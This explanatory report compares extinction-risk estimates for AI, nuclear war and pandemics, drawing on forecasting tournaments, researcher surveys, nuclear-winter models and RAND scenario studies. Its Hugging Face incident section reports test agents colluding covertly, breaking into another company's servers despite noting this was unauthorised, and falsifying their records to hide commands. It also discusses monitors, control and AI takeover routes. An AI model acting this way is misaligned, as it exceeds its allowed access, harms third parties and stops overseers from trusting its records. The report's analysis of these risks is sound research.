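The experts' estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' estimate, but both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to do so. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely a cause as AI, while the experts thought AI was the more likely cause.

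The reason seems to be that the experts thought an AI catastrophe was more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction. Dividing their extinction figures by their catastrophe figures gives about a quarter for AI and about 7% for nuclear war, though these ratios are rough because the medians come from different people. Forecasters seem to have thought that a nuclear war would eventually stop and leave survivors, whereas an AI system that could kill a tenth of humanity might keep killing. The tournament therefore supports grouping AI with nuclear war more as an extinction risk than as a risk of mass death. American adults, by contrast, ranked AI far below nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction.

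### How the forecasts have aged

The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its forecasts reflect what well-informed people thought before then. Some of its shorter-range questions about AI progress have since resolved. Superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. Counting only outcomes that occurred favours forecasters who give high probabilities, since someone who called every outcome certain would get a perfect score. Even so, both groups seem to have underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

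The superforecasters earned their record of accuracy mostly on other subjects, and on AI they did worse than the specialists. This weakens the best reason for preferring their lower estimates of AI risk, which is that record. The specialists could still be wrong about extinction, because a person can badly underestimate how soon AI will solve hard mathematics problems and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

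The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them about the same kind of catastrophe, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, but requested separate forecasts for different rates of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers.

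| AI-caused catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel reasoned that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some also expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

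The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid, so AI accounts for about two-thirds of the total. In the slow scenario its share is about 30%. A person's view of how AI compares with nuclear war and pandemics therefore depends heavily on how capable they expect AI to become. It also depends on how they classify a catastrophe that involves more than one of these dangers. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, one forecaster might count the deaths under AI and another under pandemics. Panellists who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine.

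Forecasters are far less divided about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Superforecasters therefore think a serious AI accident is likely, but doubt that it would escalate to kill hundreds of millions of people.

The threshold for catastrophe also explains an alarming recent result. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, a procedure known as a Delphi study. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if business went on as usual. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, as a bad hurricane can. The panel that gave 1%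 or less by 2030 was estimating the chance of a much larger catastrophe, one that would have to kill about 800 million people.

### What AI researchers answer

Katja Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its main question is about existential risk from AI, meaning the chance that progress in AI will lead to human extinction or to a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The question has no end date, except in one version that adds "within the next 100 years".

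The organisation ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, during the argument over Coxon's resignation. The researchers wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and 2,052 replied, a response rate of 10%. After removing people invited by mistake, they analysed 1,580 answers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the main question. The median had been 5% in 2023.

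The mean is so much higher because the answers are lopsided. Nobody can answer below 0%, but some people answer 50% or 90%. Across all three versions of the question, which 1,489 people answered, the mean was 18.2%, 51% of people gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Suppose that those below 10% averaged 3% and those between 10% and 25% averaged 13%. Then the top group's average must be:

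(18.2 − 0.49 × 3 − 0.25 × 13) ÷ 0.26 ≈ 52%

On those assumptions, about a quarter of the researchers account for three-quarters of the mean. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, but it doesn't reflect the large minority who are extremely worried, as the mean does.

Researchers became more concerned, but by less than the doubling of the median suggests. People like round numbers, so answers bunch at 5% and 10%, and the median jumps from one to the other when the share who say 10% or more passes half. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that this share was already between 37.8% and 51.4% in 2023, depending on the question. By late 2024 it had reached 51%.

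It is unclear how many of these researchers had literal extinction in mind. AI Impacts admits in its *FAQ* that the share may be low, because some respondents wrote about other terrible outcomes and AI researchers often say other issues concern them more than extinction. In the latest survey, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also cites, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Many researchers, like many American voters, therefore think the danger is real but are more concerned about something else.

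They also disagree about what to do. When asked what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current speed. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

### Who answered the survey

A 10% response rate could allow a lot of bias, because worried people may be more likely to answer a questionnaire about the future of AI. In its 2023 survey, which had a 15% response rate, AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying people and not mentioning risk in the invitation. It also checked the answers of people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was 5%, the same as everyone else's. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the subject.

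This is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the 2023 result. It can't rule out subtler differences between those who answered and those who didn't, and the 2023 checks don't cover the survey with the higher median. The latest sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from.

Its answers are also nearly two years old, and were given long before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Cybernews ran one of the few surveys of researchers since September 2026, questioning 103 people between 1 and 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity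 in the long run. The survey had few respondents and there are no earlier figures to compare it with, so it can't show whether the events of September changed researchers' minds.

### Why experts disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute's project *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to test whether discussion would help reduce their disagreement. The concerned group, made up of experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The institute asked both groups to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the long-run danger.

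Neither side moved far towards the other. Resolving one of the best cruxes they found would be expected to close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap. Their forecasts were much closer for a longer period and a wider range of harms. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within a thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when harm would come and how severe it would be. If even the best evidence due by 2030 is unlikely to settle the matter, governments can't expect to wait for agreement.

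Differences in values seem to explain little of the disagreement about existential risk from AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and two human coders checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers. The extracted arguments included 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk. The two sides mostly differed over forecasts and what causes what. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects defences to keep up with attacks, as they do with spam. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control would require perfect software, with no second chance after a mistake.

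Podcast guests are an odd sample, and people don't always give their real reasons in public. Still, the finding matches the institute's debate. It is also mildly encouraging, because evidence can in principle settle a disagreement about recovery from failures.

Field's survey of AI experts points to ignorance as another cause. He found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, thought catastrophic risks were overstated and tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, including self-preservation. The first group knew less about safety research. In the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same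 things, such as survival and resources, because these help with almost any goal.

Knowledge may make people worry, but people who are already worried also read more about AI safety. Field recruited most of his safety researchers through a fellowship in AI safety, so they would have scored high on both knowledge and worry whatever the cause. The AI Impacts check also counts against his explanation, because people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, while those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher answers. Unfamiliarity may explain why some experts dismiss the arguments, but it can't explain most of the gap between estimates of 0.12% and 20% among people who spent weeks debating them.

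### Whether such numbers can guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. They say a government that restricts what people do because of a probability must justify that probability to them, which it can do in three ways. The first is to count past cases, as an insurer does with fires in similar houses. The second is to calculate from an accepted theory, as an astronomer does to predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. The third is to rely on the judgement of a forecaster with a good enough record on similar questions.

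None of these is available for extinction by AI. Machines have never destroyed the species that built them, so there is no reference class (a set of similar cases to count). There is no settled theory of how advanced AI systems will behave. And nobody can score the forecasts, because nobody would survive an extinction to do it. Skill on ordinary questions doesn't help enough, because telling a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk takes a lot of data. You would need to see about 300 similar cases pass without a disaster to reject the 1% estimate at the usual standard of evidence.

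The surveys support this view. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. It asked others how likely this was by given years, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years. In the latest survey, the 50% date was 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an earlier poll that gave 2040–2050 for high-level machine intelligence, so the apparent trend towards earlier dates also depends on which survey you start from.

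The answers about risk also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023 the median for extinction or similar disempowerment from any AI advance was 5%, but it was 10% in the version limited to human inability to control AI, even though the narrower event can't be more likely. AI Impacts also describes a test in which Ezra Karger and his colleagues told people about rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for their estimates in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered the ordinary way. AI Impacts replies that this has happened only once, and that someone who meant 0.0001% would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a fair defence of its own survey, but when a change of format can move answers that far, the second significant figure in an estimate like 0.38% is meaningless.

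Grace replies more generally that policy always depends on guesses. A government that lets companies develop AI as fast as they can is betting that the danger is small, even if it gives no number. She adds that even rough answers disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

Refusing to estimate a risk doesn't make a decision neutral, but a decision usually implies a limit on the risk rather than a specific number. A minister who rejects a costly safety rule acts as if the risk is too small to justify the cost, which is consistent with an estimate of 0.01%, 0.001% or zero. Some measures, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents, cost little enough to make sense whether the risk is 0.4% or 10%. Others, such as a long halt to development, may make sense at only one of those figures, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to basing policy on such estimates is strongest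 there. The surveys can show that many informed people take the danger seriously, but they can't support a policy that would be right at 10% and wrong at 3%.

### Nuclear and biological estimates under the same test

Nuclear war does better on Narayanan and Kapoor's first two tests, though by less than people assume. Researchers can use the record of crises and false alarms to estimate how often countries come close to war, and physicists can model fires and smoke. But there has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, let alone one that caused human extinction. Natural pandemics have the best reference class because there have been so many. There is almost no reference class for engineered pandemics, and estimates of how much AI adds to that risk depend on a chain of uncertain judgements.

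The tournament offers a rough way to compare how reliable the estimates are, because careful groups should arrive at similar probabilities when the evidence is solid. The experts' median for nuclear catastrophe was twice the superforecasters', while for AI catastrophe it was nearly six times the superforecasters'. By this measure, the nuclear estimates for catastrophe look more reliable than the AI ones. For extinction, the nuclear and AI ratios were similar, at about seven and eight, but the ratio for engineered pathogens was about a hundred.

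Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, and specialists in any danger may exaggerate it. But the comparison suggests that these doubts apply to extinction estimates generally, not just those for AI. Someone who rejects a 3% chance of extinction by AI as guesswork has at least as much reason to doubt a 1% chance of extinction by an engineered virus. Someone who accepts the nuclear figure because nuclear weapons exist has good evidence that they could cause mass death, but much weaker evidence that they could cause human extinction.

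### Independence from the companies, and from each other

Experts with no stake in AI companies also worry about extinction, which suggests that the companies did not manufacture the concern. In 2016, when Anthropic didn't exist and OpenAI was less than a year old, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. In 2023 the medians for researchers in industry and in universities were both at least 5%. In Field's survey, industry respondents were, if anything, slightly more likely than academics to say that catastrophic risks were overstated, though there were fewer than 20 industry respondents. Superforecasters, who also have no product to sell, give much lower figures, but not zero.

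This is strong evidence against the claim that AI companies invented the fear among experts. It is weaker evidence about the public, most of whom have never heard of these surveys. It also doesn't rule out some influence on researchers, who read the same news as everyone else and often hope to work for the companies.

The individual figures that spread in September 2026 are weaker evidence than the surveys. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two that were well above Evan Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving's estimate comes from interviews with current and former staff of AI companies by Palisade Research, a non-profit. In the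 same interviews, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave an estimate of at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, another well-known safety researcher, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" but gave no number in the quoted words.

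Many of these figures are close to 10%, but they are not all estimates of the same thing. Hubinger meant extinction within a decade, while the researchers AI Impacts surveyed were asked about extinction or disempowerment at any time. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, and also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He was endorsing a number already in the news, so his answer shows that he thinks the danger is serious but hardly counts as a second estimate.

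In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. He warns that their answers aren't independent judgements, since they probably echo training data that includes the published expert polls. Citing the models as 241 more worried experts would therefore mean counting those polls again.

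## Historical records, physical models and scenario studies

The historical and physical evidence on nuclear war and pandemics is much fuller than the evidence on AI, but for all three dangers the evidence is more about mass death than extinction.

### Nuclear war since 1945

The atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed about 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of that year. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since, although hostile nuclear powers have coexisted for 77 years, starting with the Soviet Union's first bomb test in August 1949.

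The simplest way to get an annual probability from that record is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every year as a separate trial with the same unknown risk:

annual probability = (attacks so far + 1) ÷ (years so far + 2) = 1 ÷ 79 ≈ 1.3%

Laplace added the 1 because a run of zeros doesn't prove that the risk is zero, but the result depends heavily on that choice. Another standard version adds a half instead of 1, and 1 instead of 2, which gives 0.6%. The record does make very high risks unlikely, because at 3.8% a year, a run of 77 years without an attack would happen only about one time in 20. But we can't use it to tell a risk of 0.5% from one of 0.01%, because 77 years without an attack would be unsurprising at either.

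Near misses provide more data. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, officers on a Soviet submarine that American warships were harassing argued over whether to fire a nuclear torpedo. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack that turned out to be a training exercise. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 report by the London institute Chatham House, lists 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which somebody came close to using nuclear weapons.

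Thirteen cases in 41 years is about one every three years. If each had a 1% chance of ending in a nuclear attack, the annual risk was about 0.3%, and if each had a 10% chance, it was about 3%. The number of cases comes from archives, but the chance that each would have ended in an attack is a judgement about, for example, what would have happened if Petrov had been ill that night.

Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, broke the problem into smaller steps in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* in 2008. He counted three events in 50 years that could have set off a major crisis, or 6% a year. One of the three became a crisis, in Cuba. He then guessed that such a crisis had a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that this had a 10% to 50% chance of leading to full-scale war:

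0.06 × 1/3 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) ≈ 0.02% to 0.5% a year

If the risk stayed constant, that would mean a 1.5% to 31% chance of full-scale nuclear war by 2100. The range is wide because two of the four factors are guesses. The risk also changes over time, and was surely higher in October 1962 than in most years since. Some people see near misses as proof that the system is fragile, while others see them as proof that its safeguards work, because somebody stopped the launch every time. Still, each factor refers to something that has happened or nearly happened, so historians can argue about it using documents.

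### Nuclear winter

A large nuclear war could kill more people through famine than through blast and radiation. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, and harvests would fail.

In *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production due to climate disruption from nuclear war soot injection* (2022), Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated how many people would die of famine after a nuclear war. They ran a climate model with different amounts of soot, used the resulting temperatures and sunlight to simulate crops and fisheries, and calculated how many people each country could still feed two years after the war if international trade had stopped.

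| War | Soot | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, Russia and allies, 4,400 weapons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Critics mostly dispute the soot column. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fire from one small weapon in detail and concluded that little of its smoke would reach the stratosphere. On their figures, 100 such weapons would barely affect the world's climate. Robock and colleagues replied that the Los Alamos team had chosen a suburb with little to burn and had stopped its simulation too soon. In 2020 a group at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found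 that the result depended on the amount of fuel. Smoke from a densely built city could rise high enough to cool the planet, while smoke from a sparse one would mostly wash out within weeks.

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, a 2025 US National Academies report requested by Congress, traces the effects of a nuclear war from the choice of targets through fires, smoke and climate to food and society. It finds important gaps in data and models, including how much material would burn and how high the smoke would rise. Researchers probably can't close the gap over fires completely, because the only two cities ever attacked with nuclear weapons burned in 1945. But they can measure fuel in modern cities and compare their models with large wildfires, so better evidence could narrow this dispute in a way that isn't possible for most arguments about superintelligence.

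More than a billion people survive even in the worst case in the table. Xia and colleagues assumed no emergency foods and no trade, which makes their famine worse, but they left out disease and the collapse of governments, which would add to the harm. Australia and New Zealand would fare best. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a report by the research organisation RAND for the US Department of Homeland Security, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) judged nuclear war unlikely to cause human extinction. The possibility that a nuclear war would kill most of humanity is therefore well studied, but there is very little support for the idea that it would kill everyone.

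### Pandemics

Disease has the longest record of the three, and the largest toll.

| Outbreak | Deaths (estimates) | Rough share of people then alive |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–53 | 25–50 million in Europe alone | A third or more of Europeans; perhaps a tenth of humanity |
| Influenza, 1918–20 | 17–100 million, often put at 50 million | 1–5% |
| HIV/AIDS, since 1981 | More than 40 million | About 0.5%, over four decades |
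| COVID-19, 2020–21 | About 15 million | 0.2% |

Forecasters defined a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity within five years, and only the Black Death comes near that threshold. Some populations have lost a much larger share of their people. The population of the Americas fell by perhaps 90% in the century or so after 1492, as European diseases arrived along with war and enslavement.

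Statisticians can estimate how often outbreaks of a given size recur by fitting a curve to the many on record. Marco Marani and colleagues did this with four centuries of data in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021). They put the chance of a pandemic as severe as COVID-19 at about 2% a year, and of one as severe as the 1918 influenza at between 0.3% and 1.9% a year, depending on the period. Over the 74 years to 2100, the range for 1918 implies a 20% to 76% chance of at least one pandemic that severe.

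The same curve can be extrapolated much further. Duke University's announcement of the study said that a pandemic capable of killing everybody was statistically likely within 12,000 years. One reason to doubt this is that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If pandemics had caused extinction at an average rate of once in 12,000 years, the chance of our species lasting this long would have been about 1 in 17 million. Early humans lived in scattered bands among which disease spread slowly, so their survival doesn't translate directly to a world with air travel. Even so, a curve fitted to outbreaks that killed a few per cent at most is little guide to one that kills 100%, because it doesn't account for remote islands, immunity or people who isolate themselves in time.

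This record does not cover engineered pathogens. Natural viruses evolve to spread, and killing every host does not help them do so. A person designing a weapon could aim for combinations of traits that natural selection does not favor, and could release it in many places at once. The limited evidence from deliberate attacks suggests, if anything, a lower risk. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1990s and failed, and the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 killed five people. These cases show that biological attacks were difficult for the people who tried them, but they are weak evidence of what a better-equipped attacker could do.

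### The Hugging Face incident

The historical record for AI contains incidents but no catastrophes. Two accounts of the most serious incident appeared on 26 August 2026. OpenAI published one, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other is by three people who spent six days at OpenAI: two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

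OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. It gave each agent (a copy of a model working by itself) a program with a known weakness and told it to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other. The test's designers estimated that they had unintentionally made roughly 30–40% of the tasks impossible, because the weakness couldn't be used to retrieve the text.

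AI agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could use a shared system for installing software to leave each other messages and reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

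Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task. But a paper they had read led them to expect that the test would check how they got the text, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that check worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the operation gained them nothing.

Several details are more worrying than the break-in itself. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorised but continued anyway, in one case after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Others refused to take part. Agents also worked out how to make their records show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found such fakes in about 7% of the records they examined, though all appeared to be small tests. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders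 who handled a related security incident in early July didn't grasp its significance. OpenAI's security alarm went off only on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

### An engineering fault or a loss of control

Andrew Ng regards what happened as "engineering problems to be solved". In a New Delhi speech reported by NDTV Profit, he compared AI to aviation, where nobody can control an aeroplane perfectly but decades of finding and fixing faults have made flying safe. An article from the University of Sydney similarly attributes what happened to a gross failure of security governance at OpenAI. It criticises the phrase "going rogue" for making the technology sound grander than it is and excusing the company.

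OpenAI's findings give this reading considerable support. The agents ran without the safeguards used in its public products. When OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with the instructions and set-up it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system, which reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Both results come from the company whose conduct is in question, and it ran the tests after it knew what to look for. Even so, missing monitors and impossible tasks are ordinary faults that can be fixed with standard methods.

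The other reading focuses on the agents' behaviour. Once the faults allowed it, they cooperated, attacked another company and falsified records without being told to. OpenAI found that unauthorised messages between agents had become more common during a training run, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. It called the incident a "warning shot". CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had.

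The July incident was both a loss of control, in the sense used here, and an engineering fault. The two camps disagree about whether repairs will keep up with failures. Aviation became safe because each crash killed a limited number of people and left wreckage for investigators to study. Ng's comparison holds if dangerous AI failures remain small and visible. It fails if a later system can hide its failures, or if the first failure at some higher level of ability is too large to recover from. The falsified records matter more than the stolen data because they bear on the first of these conditions. The incident supports Ng's comparison in that it was small enough to learn from and OpenAI has changed its practices because of it, but the company responsible didn't notice it for more than a week.

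### From one incident to extinction

The July 2026 incident shows that AI agents can act together against their developer's intentions, but a single incident can't show how often this happens. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced it. METR thinks a full investigation should answer these questions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records, and those agents ran on one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

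The rule for updating on a warning applies to incidents too. If someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, and thinks an incident like this one is twice as likely in a world heading for extinction as in a world that isn't, her estimate should rise to about 6%. If she already expected capable agents to misbehave in either world, the incident is about equally likely in both, and her estimate should barely move. A sceptic who had said such things couldn't happen has more to revise, though mainly about how agents behave and only indirectly about whether they will kill everyone.

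The two are very different. The agents did not appear to be trying to hurt anyone. They ran on OpenAI's computers and stopped when their runs ended.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In 2025 a physical scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND tried to work out how AI could cause human extinction. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by the lead researcher, Michael Vermeer, describes their method. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it by examining three technologies an AI might use. They considered only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they didn't count a collapse of civilisation as extinction.

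| Method | RAND's conclusion | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | More than 12,000 warheads are still too few to reach everyone, to irradiate all farmland or to match the dust from the dinosaurs' asteroid. |
| Pathogens | Can't be ruled out | Isolated communities would survive the first wave, and something would have to find them. |
| Geoengineering (heating the planet with powerful industrial gases) | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | Someone would have to make hundreds of millions of tonnes of gas without being stopped. |

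A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and RAND thought a few thousand could eventually restore the species. RAND also suggested, in a passage of its report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), that a pathogen would not need to be so lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres. A much smaller population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

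In every scenario the AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running with no humans to maintain it. The last matters because an AI that killed most of the people who run power stations would probably lose its own electricity supply before it could kill everyone else.

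The agents of July 2026 had some of these capabilities to a small degree. They deceived their overseers in small ways and took control of computers, though not of physical machinery. They did not aim to cause extinction and could not have kept running without OpenAI's electricity. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally, but that none of the three scenarios could happen by accident.

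Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the study looks at the wrong stage. Once an AI had taken control, it could order some people to kill others, as governments have done with simple weapons, and take as long as it liked to kill the rest. This is a fair reply to the point that isolated communities would survive a pandemic, since an AI in control could spend centuries looking for them. But it assumes that the AI already has power over everybody, and there is less evidence for that step than for any other. The argument will therefore make RAND's obstacles seem small only to readers who already think a takeover is likely.

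The study also can't rule out a nuclear route, because a superintelligence might think of methods that the three researchers didn't. RAND gave no probabilities, so a route it found possible may still be improbable. The study is most useful as a list of things to watch for. For example, an AI that can run its own power supply and repair its own machines would remove an obstacle that now protects us.

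### AI as a route to the older dangers

RAND's first two scenarios involve nuclear weapons and disease, so AI may act through these older dangers as well as being a separate danger. It could also make them worse even if extinction were not the aim.

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, describe six ways in which AI in or around nuclear weapons and their command systems could make escalation more likely. RAND's report on extinction considers three of its own: a government might add AI to its nuclear decision-making, disinformation or false data might convince leaders that they were under attack, or an AI might gain unauthorised access to the systems. None of these three requires a superintelligence, and the first doesn't require malice. Machines produced the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, and people caught them because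 they had a few minutes to question what they saw. An AI that shortened that time would weaken one of the safeguards that have kept false alarms from leading to nuclear war, while one that recognised false alarms better than a tired officer would strengthen those safeguards.

In a 2025 article, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, other researchers at RAND examined possible paths from AI to a major war and thought such a war unlikely. Even an unlikely path can matter, because the baseline risk of nuclear war is already high. If the annual chance of nuclear war were 0.5% and AI raised it to 0.6%, the added risk would total about 5% over 50 years. Nearly all of that would be a risk of mass death rather than extinction, since a nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone.

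Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, limiting heat-trapping chemicals and improving pandemic surveillance, along with research on AI safety. The first three would leave a hostile AI fewer ways to cause harm, and would be worth doing even if no such AI ever existed.

### The argument from precedent

When people hear a new prediction of human extinction, they often take comfort from humanity's survival so far, which is reasonable for old dangers. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used humanity's 200,000 years of survival to estimate the natural risk in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They found that the annual chance of extinction from all natural causes together is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000, or about 0.1% a century.

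That calculation works only for causes that were present throughout those 200,000 years, such as asteroids, volcanoes and natural plagues. It doesn't work for nuclear weapons, which have existed for only 81 years. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the academic literature, separates ancient cataclysms that might have wiped out humans from new threats that humans have created, including AI and engineered biology.

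The historical record for AI is too short to put a useful limit on the risk. If agents able to break into other companies' systems by themselves have existed for two years, the method that capped the annual risk of nuclear attack at about 3.8% would cap the annual risk of an AI catastrophe at 78%. Nobody believes the risk is close to that high, but the reasons for thinking it is lower have to come from other evidence, such as the obstacles that RAND describes.

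Another version of the argument is that people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, so the AI researchers are probably wrong too. This record gives some reason to doubt a person whose only evidence is conviction. But it is weaker statistical evidence than it seems, because nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction. Survivors could record a lesser disaster, such as an AI system killing a tenth of humanity, so the absence of any such event is real evidence about the systems built so far, though much weaker evidence about systems that can do things no earlier one could.

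## Trials and forecasts of what AI adds to biological and nuclear danger

AI has not caused an epidemic or a nuclear war, and people could cause either without it, so this section looks at how much AI adds to the danger. In biology, researchers have measured part of this with a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Nobody has published anything comparable for nuclear weapons.

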